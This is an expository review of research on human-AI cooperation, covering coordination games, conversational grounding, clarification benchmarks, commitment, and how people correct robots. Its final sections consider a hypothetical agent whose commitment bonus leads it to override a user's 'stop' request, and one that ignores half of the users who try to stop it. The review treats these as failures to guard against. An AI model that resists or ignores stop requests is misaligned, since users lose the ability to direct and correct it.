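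A bigger difference is that the agent is given the goal in advance. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of a human preference that the score does not reflect. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who disliked onions tried to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. It had trained with many partners with different conventions and levels of skill, but they had all learned to maximise the same score.

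Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and can't guarantee that the agent will respect a partner's preferences. A software assistant will often be in the same position as the agent with the onions. Even if it is skilled at working with different people, it may keep replacing the quiet hotel its user chose if it assumes the user wants the cheapest one.

In most of these games, the partners cannot talk. Sheng and Paleja banned speech to test whether people and agents could coordinate by watching each other. The lack of speech makes the games harder than ordinary cooking, where someone can say "I'll do the onions". The games also can't show whether an agent would understand such a sentence, or whether it would ask before adding an ingredient its partner didn't want.

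The participants may also be unusual. Carroll and colleagues and McDonald and Gonzalez recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, while Strouse and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used Prolific, a similar service. They expected a short paid game with a clear score, and some earned a bonus for playing well. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded six of their 29 participants because they were almost completely inactive or left the web page for most of a round. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment, but an assistant's users will often stop paying attention or leave in the middle of a task.

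A low score is more informative than a high one. If an agent keeps blocking people in a simulated kitchen where everyone wants the same soup, it is unlikely to do better in a real kitchen where people want different soups. To learn more from a high score, researchers could privately tell the person halfway through a round that the customer now wants tomato soup instead of onion. They could then count how many more onions the agent adds and check whether the person can get it to stop without standing in front of the pot.

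## Common ground and repair in language-based assistants

In most cooperative games, players can't tell each other "I'll do the onions". A language-based assistant can, but the sentence helps only if both partners understand it the same way. The psychologist Herbert Clark has studied how people make sure they understand each other. He treats conversation as a joint action, in which speaking and listening are two parts of one activity.

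In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare conversation to a piano duet. Just as the pianists have to play the same piece and keep time with each other, two speakers have to agree on what they are talking about, and each has to speak when the other is listening. Both kinds of coordination depend on common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that partners assume they share.

### Presenting and accepting

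In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Asking the question was the first phase, the presentation. In the second phase, the acceptance, she had to show that she had understood it. Her "no" did so, because it makes sense only as an answer to his question.

People can also accept a contribution by saying "uh huh" or by continuing to pay attention. These responses are weaker evidence of understanding than a relevant answer, because an answer can expose a misunderstanding. In a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where, which shows that he has misunderstood "meet".

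Partners in a conversation continue until both believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. This criterion depends on what the partners are doing. Few people would repeat gossip back to the(ir) partner to check it, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

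A short calculation shows why the criterion should rise with the cost of a mistake. Suppose that acting on the wrong interpretation costs *L* minutes, while asking costs *a* minutes and always gets the right answer. If the listener's confidence in an interpretation is *c*, acting at once costs (1 − *c*)*L* on average. The listener should therefore act without asking only if

*c* > 1 − *a*/*L*.

If asking takes one minute and a mistake wastes two, a listener who is 50% confident of having understood can act without asking. If a mistake wastes five hours, the listener needs to be about 99.7% confident.

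People also try to keep the combined effort of both partners low. A speaker often gives a rough description and lets the listener ask questions, because this takes less effort overall than composing a perfect sentence. Users who give an assistant short, vague instructions are doing what works with other people, but it works only if the assistant helps check what they mean.

### Building with and without a view of the work

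Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, tested how much this checking matters. A director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models that only the director could see. In 14 pairs, the director could watch the builder's workspace, and in another 14, a low barrier hid it. Ten more directors recorded their instructions for builders who listened later and could rewind freely.

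| How the partners worked | Models with errors | Building time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, workspace visible | 4% | 90 s |
| Talking, workspace hidden | 5% | 194 s |
| Recorded instructions | 39% | 245 s |

Being able to talk prevented most errors, and seeing the workspace saved time. When both partners could see the workspace, they used 213 words per model, compared with 450 when it was hidden. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

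In the videos, builders often held a block just above where they thought it belonged and waited. The director could then say "yes" or correct them before they attached it. When the workspace was hidden, builders had to describe what they had done, and pairs spent 21% of their time on checking, compared with 5% when it was visible.

The recorded instructions seem to have failed mainly because of what the directors said. One builder got all ten models wrong, and a second builder using the same recording got nine wrong.

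### "Clean up the project folder"

An assistant and a user can understand the same instruction differently. For example, a user tells an assistant to clean up a project folder that includes 12 old drafts of a report. In the user's office, cleaning up means sorting files into subfolders and keeping every draft, because clients sometimes ask how a figure changed. The assistant takes it to mean deleting anything that a newer version has replaced. Either meaning would work as a convention if both partners expected it.

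If the agent replies "Sure, I'll clean up the folder", the user learns nothing about which meaning it has in mind. The agent has better options:

| What the agent does | Which mismatches it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Presents its interpretation: "I'll delete 12 old drafts and sort the rest" | Even ones the agent hasn't thought of, if the user reads the message | A message to read and a wait |
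| Asks: "Should I delete the old drafts or keep them?" | Only ones the agent suspects | A question to answer and a wait |
| Moves the drafts to a folder called "To delete" | Any that the user notices before someone empties the folder | Broken links and the time to move files back |

A question has an advantage over a proposal because the user can't answer it by clicking "approve" without reading. But the agent will ask about the drafts only if it realises that some people keep them.

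Reversible actions suit an agent whose user is asleep. The agent needs to be about 99.7% sure before deleting the drafts if rebuilding them would take five hours, but only 80% sure before moving them if moving them back would take five minutes. It could therefore sort the files and move the drafts overnight, leave a message explaining what it did, and delete nothing until the user replies.

### Do assistants ask?

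Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for this kind of checking in real conversations. They used logs from two sets of chats with OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled each turn:

| Share of turns | AI assistant | Person playing the assistant |
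|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that users of the AI assistants clarified three times as often as the assistants did. But the people who played assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, and their users rarely had to correct them. So the number of clarifying questions alone can't explain the difference between the AI and human assistants. The human assistants did ask more follow-up questions, and the tasks differed between the datasets.

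Misunderstandings tended to come in runs. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns addressed a misunderstanding, for example by rewording an earlier request. After one such turn, the user's next turn had a 30% chance of doing the same. One misunderstanding may lead to another, or some requests may be hard to understand.

The researchers also built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. The correct response is a clarifying question for some messages, a follow-up question for others, and a direct answer for the rest. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question, but on only 2% of those that needed one.

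These scores probably understate how well the models did. Rifts counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but a list of common causes could be a useful answer. The benchmark also depends on a program that predicts from the opening message how the user will continue, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. Shaikh and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the program's prediction had been correct and confident.

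When a similar program told the smaller Llama model when to ask, its score rose to 54%. The model could evidently ask questions but seldom did so unprompted. By the end of 2026, newer models had replaced all of those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to how often current assistants ask.

### Building on what a partner has accepted

Partners also need to use what they have already established. In experiments on conventions, people shortened their descriptions once a listener had understood them. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, do the same.

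A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to find them among a larger set. The two could exchange as many typed messages as they wanted. They did this for four rounds with the same baskets in different orders. The AI partner was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off:

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
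| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| Person | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No reliable change |

Human pairs used fewer words each round. One pair referred to a difficult basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". Pairs of AI partners used about 1,350 words in the first round and 1,380 in the last. The AI matchers usually repeated the director's whole description, but sometimes still chose the wrong basket. Repeating a description confirms its wording but doesn't show which basket the matcher has in mind.

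Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground" seems too strong. Some of its errors came from describing the baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to keep track of the task. In follow-up tests between AI partners, GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% with reasoning turned on. At the highest reasoning setting, its descriptions also shrank from 663 words in the first round to 327 in the last, and it reused about 70% of the wording each time. People shorten and reuse their descriptions in a similar way, although the model's conversations as a whole stayed long. The researchers ran each of these tests only once or twice, and never with human partners.

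Pairs of different models did worse than pairs of the same model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever was the director. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 8% with one assignment of roles and 63% with the roles swapped. Zeng and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which human pairs and AI pairs both improved over 50 rounds, while human-AI pairs did badly. Some models may therefore be able to form conventions with a partner like themselves but have trouble adapting to a different kind.

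### What text leaves out

Two people working side by side can see the same objects, point at them and interrupt each other mid-sentence. Clark and Brennan explain how text makes each of these harder. Even an "okay" is difficult to time when both partners are typing. Text lets people reread messages and revise their own before sending them. But mistakes in an email are harder to repair, and readers are less forgiving of them because the sender could have corrected them.

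In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested a shared view of the work as a partial substitute. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text. A helper could see the finished pattern and told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place and where. The person was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half of each group, the helper also received a snapshot of the worker's board whenever the worker sent a message.

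Pairs with GPT-4.1 solved reliably more puzzles when they had a shared view of the workspace. In Clark and Krych's study, human pairs without this view avoided errors by talking more. The GPT-4.1 pairs without it did not use reliably more words than those with it, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less. When one worker asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. The GPT-4.1 pairs did not become more accurate over the four puzzles, with or without the shared view.

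GPT-4.1 also did not apply earlier corrections to later puzzles. One person told it to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. People adapted to the model more readily than it adapted to them, and some began to use the code numbers it gave the pieces. These were short and unambiguous, but people had to look them up or remember them.

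Users may not make up for an assistant that doesn't check. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed their partner was an AI. In the basket study, some human matchers at first asked the AI director questions but then gave up.

For the project folder, the substitutes might look like this:

| Side by side | With an agent |
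|---|---|
| Watching the work change | A live view of the folder |
| Holding a block over its place before attaching it | A preview of the new folder before any files move |
| Pointing and saying "this one" | Highlighting a file or giving its exact name |
| Seeing that the partner has looked away | Waiting for a specific reply before deleting anything |

A shared view can still omit information that people need to work together. Poelitz and colleagues describe a bicycle repair experiment in which people did better side by side than at a distance, but a video link was not significantly better than sound alone. Similarly, a user watching an agent move files might not notice that it has also changed who can open them.

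### Agreeing on new signs

Sometimes partners start without shared names and can't see the same things. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*. Each of 69 people worked with an artificial agent to sort ten notched circles into groups A, B and C. People could see each circle's brightness, size and notch angle, but not its colour. The agent had information about only brightness and colour. Neither had enough information to sort the circles accurately alone. They took turns proposing a letter for a circle, which the other accepted or rejected.

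The agent was a statistical model, not a language model. In one version, it accepted a person's proposal with probability

*r* = min(1, P(*c* | new letter) / P(*c* | current letter)),

where *c* is the category in which the agent had placed the circle. If that category was half as likely under the new letter as under the current one, the agent accepted half the time. Other versions accepted every proposal or rejected every one.

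Okumura and colleagues worked out how the letters would be distributed if someone had both partners' information, then scored how closely the agent's letters matched, from 0 to 1. The selective agent averaged 0.77, the one that always accepted proposals 0.72, and the one that always rejected them 0.47. The difference between the first two was not statistically reliable. Taking account of the person's proposals therefore clearly helped the agent, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent also has to judge each proposal against its own evidence. The people's sorting did not differ reliably between the three versions of the agent.

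The letters had no meaning beforehand, so the agent risked little by accepting them. But "clean up" has several meanings, and an agent that accepts the phrase but interprets it in its own way may delete the drafts.

### Dialogue or written rules?

*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) argues that many failures of this kind come from how developers design agents. In its example, one agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM and the second replies "Confirmed", but they assume different time zones. Most agents plan privately and use language to receive instructions and report results, so neither agent has a reason to check.

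İnan and colleagues want dialogue to be part of planning. An agent would weigh asking a question against its other possible actions, and ask when it was too uncertain about what its partner meant. It would record what both partners had accepted separately from its own guesses. Evaluators would check whether the agent had verified its interpretation before acting, as well as whether the task succeeded. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

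One could reply that clear instructions would prevent misunderstandings with less effort. A team could write "all times are in UTC" and "keep every draft" in its project rules. The agent could read these rules before each task, including at night when nobody is available to answer questions. One sentence could prevent the same mistake hundreds of times. The rules could also preserve corrections like the one GPT-4.1 failed to carry into the next puzzle.

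İnan and colleagues object that trying to specify everything in advance takes a lot of resources and fails when something unexpected happens. The Lego recordings give this objection some support, since builders who couldn't ask questions made far more errors. But the directors instructing them spoke spontaneously and never saw the results. Clark and Krych point out that professional writers learn to make themselves understood without immediate feedback. A team can also revise a rule after it fails, so written rules would probably go wrong less often than the 39% figure suggests.

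A more basic problem is that people can also interpret rules differently. "Keep every draft" doesn't specify whether an exported PDF or an accidental copy counts as a draft. The team could add a definition, but that may be ambiguous too. A rule about when to ask can have the same problem. Zeng and colleagues suggested in their instructions that the AI partners confirm when necessary, and the AI partners confirmed almost everything.

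Written rules preserve an agreement well, but the user and the agent still need to find out whether they agree, either by talking or by having the agent take a reversible action that the user can inspect. Once the user has explained what "clean up" means, the agent can offer to add "sort files and keep all drafts" to the rules so that it doesn't have to ask again.

A written rule is common ground only among people who know about it. Suppose an agent has a rule to keep old drafts, and a new colleague who hasn't read it asks the agent to clean up the folder, expecting the drafts to be deleted. If the agent follows the rule, the colleague has to ask again. If the rule were to delete old drafts, a colleague who expected to keep them might lose them permanently.

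## Commitment, monitoring and the ability to correct a partner

Partners who agree on what "clean up" means may still not finish the job, because one of them may get bored, find something more attractive to do or change their mind. Commitment keeps people contributing to a joint action anyway, so that others can rely on them. It can also keep them going when they ought to stop, so partners need to notice when the work is going wrong and be able to correct each other.

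### Owing a contribution, and feeling that one does

Philosophers usually define a commitment by an exchange. For example, if Susie tells Jennifer that she will pick up the children from school, Jennifer acknowledges this, and both know that they have an understanding, then Susie has an obligation to Jennifer. Margaret Gilbert gives a related account of joint action, in which people are jointly committed once each has openly expressed readiness to take part. Each then owes the other their part, and neither can normally cancel the commitment alone.

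In one of Gilbert's examples, two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together every day. One day Polly doesn't turn up, and the next day she apologises and says she was ill. They never agreed to meet, but Gilbert thinks that what has happened between them is enough to commit them both.

Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, point out that Polly could feel she owed Pam an explanation even before they spoke. They describe this feeling in terms of expectations. Suppose Carla is running for a lift and Victor is standing by the door-hold button. Carla senses that Victor is committed to the extent that she expects him to help because she wants to catch the lift and needs his help. Victor feels committed to the extent that his belief that she expects his help motivates him. He has promised nothing, and either of them could feel this way without the other.

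A sense of commitment comes in degrees, unlike an obligation of Gilbert's kind, which either exists or doesn't. Polly's sense of commitment should be stronger if she and Pam have been meeting for three years rather than three weeks, if Pam has stopped bringing her own lighter, or if Pam climbs five flights of stairs to meet her.

Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons why Victor might press the button. He may want to fulfil Carla's expectation, or he may see what she is trying to do and start treating it as his own goal, which they call goal slippage. They know of no direct evidence for goal slippage, but the distinction matters a great deal if Carla changes her mind.

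### Do people persist for a partner who has made an effort?

People should feel more committed to a partner who has visibly worked hard, because that partner probably cares about the result. Székely and Michael (2018) tested this in *Investing in Commitment* with the computer game Snake. Participants steered a snake left and right while a partner steered it up and down to collect apples. Before each round, someone had to unlock the game by deciphering 3 or 12 distorted characters. The apples then appeared more and more slowly, and the participant chose when to end the round.

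A program always played the partner, but the researchers told people different things about it. Székely, Powell and colleagues, in *The Perception of a Robot Partner’s Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, later told people that they were playing with iCub, a humanoid robot, over the internet. Each version had 26 participants:

| Who deciphered the characters, as far as people knew | Round length after 12 characters | Round length after 3 characters |
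|---|---|---|
| A person they had met | 85.5 s | 78.3 s |
| The iCub robot | 83.5 s | 74.0 s |
| A computer program | 99.1 s | 98.1 s |
| The participant | 82.7 s | 85.3 s |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically reliable. People also had to wait longer for 12 characters, but the wait made no measurable difference when they knew their partner was a program. Still, finding an effect in one small experiment and not in another doesn't prove that the two effects differ. People played longest with the plain program, so they had not given up on it.

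*Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted by perception* (Chennells and Michael, 2018) tested persistence with a more effortful task. Twenty-seven people had to press a key faster and faster to make coins appear. When their partner seemed to have done a difficult task first, they kept going for 144 seconds instead of 126 and earned more points, but they did not react to the coins any faster.

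Powell and Michael argue in *Feeling committed to a robot* that commitment could help people stay patient when a robot works badly and vigilant when it works so well that they get bored. These experiments support the claim about patience. They provide no evidence that people who persist longer also pay closer attention, although participants caught over 99% of the coins and had little room to improve.

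People can also become more committed to a partner who adapts to them. In *The fruits of our labour*, people pressed a key to charge batteries for partners they had drummed with. When they thought both partners were able to adapt, they pressed it about 53 more times for one who had matched their timing than for one who hadn't. When they thought the partner who hadn't matched them was unable to adapt, the difference was about 18. A user may therefore forgive an agent that can't follow the office's filing rules more readily than one that seems able to follow them but doesn't.

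### Monitoring the joint outcome

Partners also have to check whether the work is succeeding. Vesper and colleagues describe an experiment that recorded the brain activity of expert musicians playing duets. The musicians' brains responded similarly to notes that sounded wrong in their own part and in their partner's. This suggests that they monitored the music as a whole as well as their own playing. But a trained listener might also react to a wrong note in a recording, so the response alone doesn't show that the musicians were monitoring a shared goal.

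To correct a mistake, people also need to know who made it. In *Not all errors are alike*, Paas, Novembre and colleagues (2021) explain that this depends on the sense of agency, the feeling that you caused something yourself. This sense becomes unclear when two pianists play the same notes at the same time. A user and an agent who edit the same paragraph face a similar problem, but the software can solve it by recording who changed each word.

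### Less checking, equal trust

People sometimes put in less effort in a team than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for it in people who searched circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected. Those who followed the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed than those who worked alone, even though both groups searched almost all of each board and took their time. The people who followed the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

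*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* argues that loafing is likely when two people inspect the same item, because their work is redundant and nobody can easily judge each person's contribution. A company could make contributions easier to judge by occasionally planting a known defect and telling each inspector whether they found it.

Other responses to machine partners vary. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to human partners and to artificial ones that performed equally well. Their meta-analysis combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that people showed less of the response with an artificial partner:

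| Response | Difference | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | 11 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | 9 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | 12 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | 23 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | 8 |
| Saying that they trusted the partner | −0.11 | 25 |
| Relying on the partner | −0.02 | 18 |
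| Feeling in control themselves | 0.01 | 9 |
| Performing the task well | 0.01 | 23 |

The last four differences were not statistically reliable. People rated the artificial partners as less competent but relied on them about as much. Similar reliance is reasonable when the partners perform equally well, but it doesn't show that people rely on either kind of partner the right amount.

The result for responsibility depends on the method. It was −0.63 in nine online studies where people imagined an interaction. In three laboratory studies with real interactions it was −0.19, which was not a reliable difference. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, before agents commonly worked unattended in people's accounts. A person who feels in control of a game might not feel in control of work an agent did overnight.

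### When people correct a robot

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people whose only job was to correct a robot. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm elsewhere if they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, though it followed fixed plans. Without correction, 25% of these plans would have succeeded for half the participants, and 75% for the rest.

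Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its errors. They found the opposite:

| Mistake by the person | Robot with 25% success | Robot with 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a failure uncorrected | 11.3% of failures | 2.8% of failures |
| Correcting a success | 2.0% of successes | 9.8% of successes |

People also stepped in sooner with the better robot. When both robots moved efficiently, people corrected the better one with 14% of its path left and the worse one with 5% left. Legible movement did not measurably improve people's judgements about when to step in. Each combination of competence and movement had only ten people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

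Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. People may also have tired of correcting a robot that needed help in 48 of its 64 attempts. Because a robot that fails a quarter of the time still keeps its supervisor busy, the study can't show how people would supervise an agent that fails once in a thousand attempts, when complacency seems much more likely.

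Developers who train robots on corrections often take silence as approval, which the rates above show is risky. With the worse robot, the average person left about 5.4 failures and 15.7 successes uncorrected, so 26% of the uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% for the better robot. Wang and colleagues report 4% for the worse robot and 7% for the better one, and advise developers to rely less on silence when the robot is competent. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with their other results, which support relying on it more.

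### Does a cooperative partner feel cooperative?

According to the joint activity theory that Gary Klein and colleagues developed, successful teams need common ground, interpredictability (partners can predict each other accurately) and directability (partners can redirect each other as conditions change). Steady timing, for example, helps with interpredictability, and a working stop button helps with directability.

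*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, April 2026) introduced two questionnaires for rating a partner. In the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which builds on this theory, people rate 14 statements from 1 to 6 on such things as whether the partner made its aims clear. The nine items of the Teaming Perception Scale cover whether the two felt like a team and what each contributed.

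The researchers tested the scales on 94 students playing Hanabi, 182 people checking facts with chatbots and 133 drivers using Tesla's trip planner. The drivers completed only the first scale, because the planner has too little agency to be a teammate. Answers to the cooperativity statements were highly consistent with each other in every sample. The Hanabi players rated three partners:

| Partner | Cooperativity | Teaming, overall | Teaming, own contribution |
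|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Agent with rules based on human play | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The cooperativity scale distinguished all three partners, but the teaming scale did not reliably separate the human from the rule-based agent. People learned which partner was human before they filled in the questionnaires, so part of the human's advantage may come from that knowledge. They also gave their own contribution about the same rating with every partner, which suggests that people are poor judges of it, or that Hanabi gives them little choice about cooperating.

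The cooperativity scale originally had a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner could tell that the two approached the goal differently. Attig and colleagues dropped it because answers to it fitted poorly with answers to the other statements and people were unsure how to respond. Dropping it makes statistical sense, but it was the statement most relevant to partners with different conventions. Without it, an agent could score well by being clear and helpful to people who already work the way it does.

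High scores also don't establish that an agent is safe. Attig and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare the scores with objective measures such as error rates. Rare failures would barely affect an average. Suppose 5% of users try to stop an agent and it ignores half of them. If the ignored users rate it 1 and everyone else rates it 5, the average is still 4.9. To measure directability, researchers should tell every participant to stop the agent at a random moment and record what it does next.

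### An agent that wants to finish and a user who wants to stop

Suppose an agent is moving 3,000 family photos to a new account, copying each one and then deleting the original. After 1,200 photos, the user says "stop". Should the agent have anything like a human sense of commitment?

There is a good case for building agents that stay committed to a task. An agent that drops a job whenever it becomes slow or another task looks more rewarding will leave work half done, such as photo libraries split between accounts. Users can plan around an agent that finishes what it starts. Long tasks contain many distractions and temptations, and *The Compass of Commitment* (Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael, 2025) describes commitment as something that shields a goal from both.

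A request to stop can look like one more distraction to an agent committed to a task. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish gritted-teeth commitment, in which people force themselves to resist temptation, from engaged commitment, in which they are too absorbed to notice it. An agent could fail in either way, by treating "stop" as an obstacle to overcome or by continuing to copy without checking for messages.

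To see how the first failure could happen, suppose an agent assigns 10 points to finishing a task and a 20-point penalty to overriding a genuine request to stop. It is 95% sure that the user means the request, so the expected penalty for continuing is 19 points and it stops. If its developers add a 15-point bonus for commitment, finishing is worth 25 points and it continues. A larger penalty would fix this example, but a longer task might come with a larger bonus. It is safer to weigh the commitment bonus against obstacles and other tasks, but never against the user's request to stop.

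The accounts of commitment differ on what happens when the user abandons the goal. If the user and the agent were jointly committed in Gilbert's sense, the user would owe the agent their part and couldn't simply withdraw. An agent that tries only to fulfil the user's expectations has no reason to continue once the user no longer expects it to. In goal slippage, the agent has made moving the photos its own goal and may continue anyway. Michael and colleagues propose a test for children that would also work for agents, in which the other person abandons the goal to see whether the helper keeps going.

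The agent should stop when the user tells it to, even though people sometimes say "stop" on impulse and regret it. It can't reliably tell an impulse from a good reason it doesn't know about, and the user can restart the transfer more easily than recover a deleted photo. The agent can still warn the user that 1,200 photos now exist only in the new account and, if the user asked it beforehand not to let them give up, remind them of that.

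Commitment can also affect the user. Székely and colleagues suggest that showing a robot's effort could be an easy way to keep people patient. The same display could discourage someone from stopping an agent that is making no progress, especially if the effort is fictitious, as it was in the experiments. An agent should report what it has achieved and what remains, without adding how hard it has worked.

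### Handing back a half-finished task

Stopping immediately isn't always safe. If a robot is holding one end of a sofa on a staircase, it should stop climbing but keep its grip. The agent with the photos should finish checking the current copy or discard it, and delete nothing more. It can then hand the task back in four steps:

1. **Say where things stand.** "1,200 photos are in the new account only. The other 1,800 are still in the old one."
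2. **Point out anything unfinished or urgent.** "The old account closes on Friday."
3. **Give back control.** The agent cancels any scheduled transfers and gives up its permission to delete.
4. **Wait for a new instruction.** The original request no longer counts as permission.

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) offers a way to build the last step into an agent. In its formal model, the agent proposes an action and the person evaluates it before the system carries it out or rejects it. The model also tracks how much attention the person is paying. An agent could therefore propose resuming and, if nobody is paying attention, leave everything as it is.

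Sometimes the agent is the one that has to stop, perhaps because it has lost access to the new account. Michael and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attractive alternative tempted young children away from a game with an adult. Children who had made a commitment were less likely to leave, and when they did, they were more likely to "take leave" of the adult first. An agent should likewise tell the user before it leaves, while someone else still has time to take over.

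A user who says "stop" may want to pause the transfer, cancel it, or have the agent put all the photos back. The agent should halt first, because all three meanings require it, and then ask which one the user meant. If it immediately starts copying 1,200 photos back to the old account, a user who only wanted a pause will have to stop it again.
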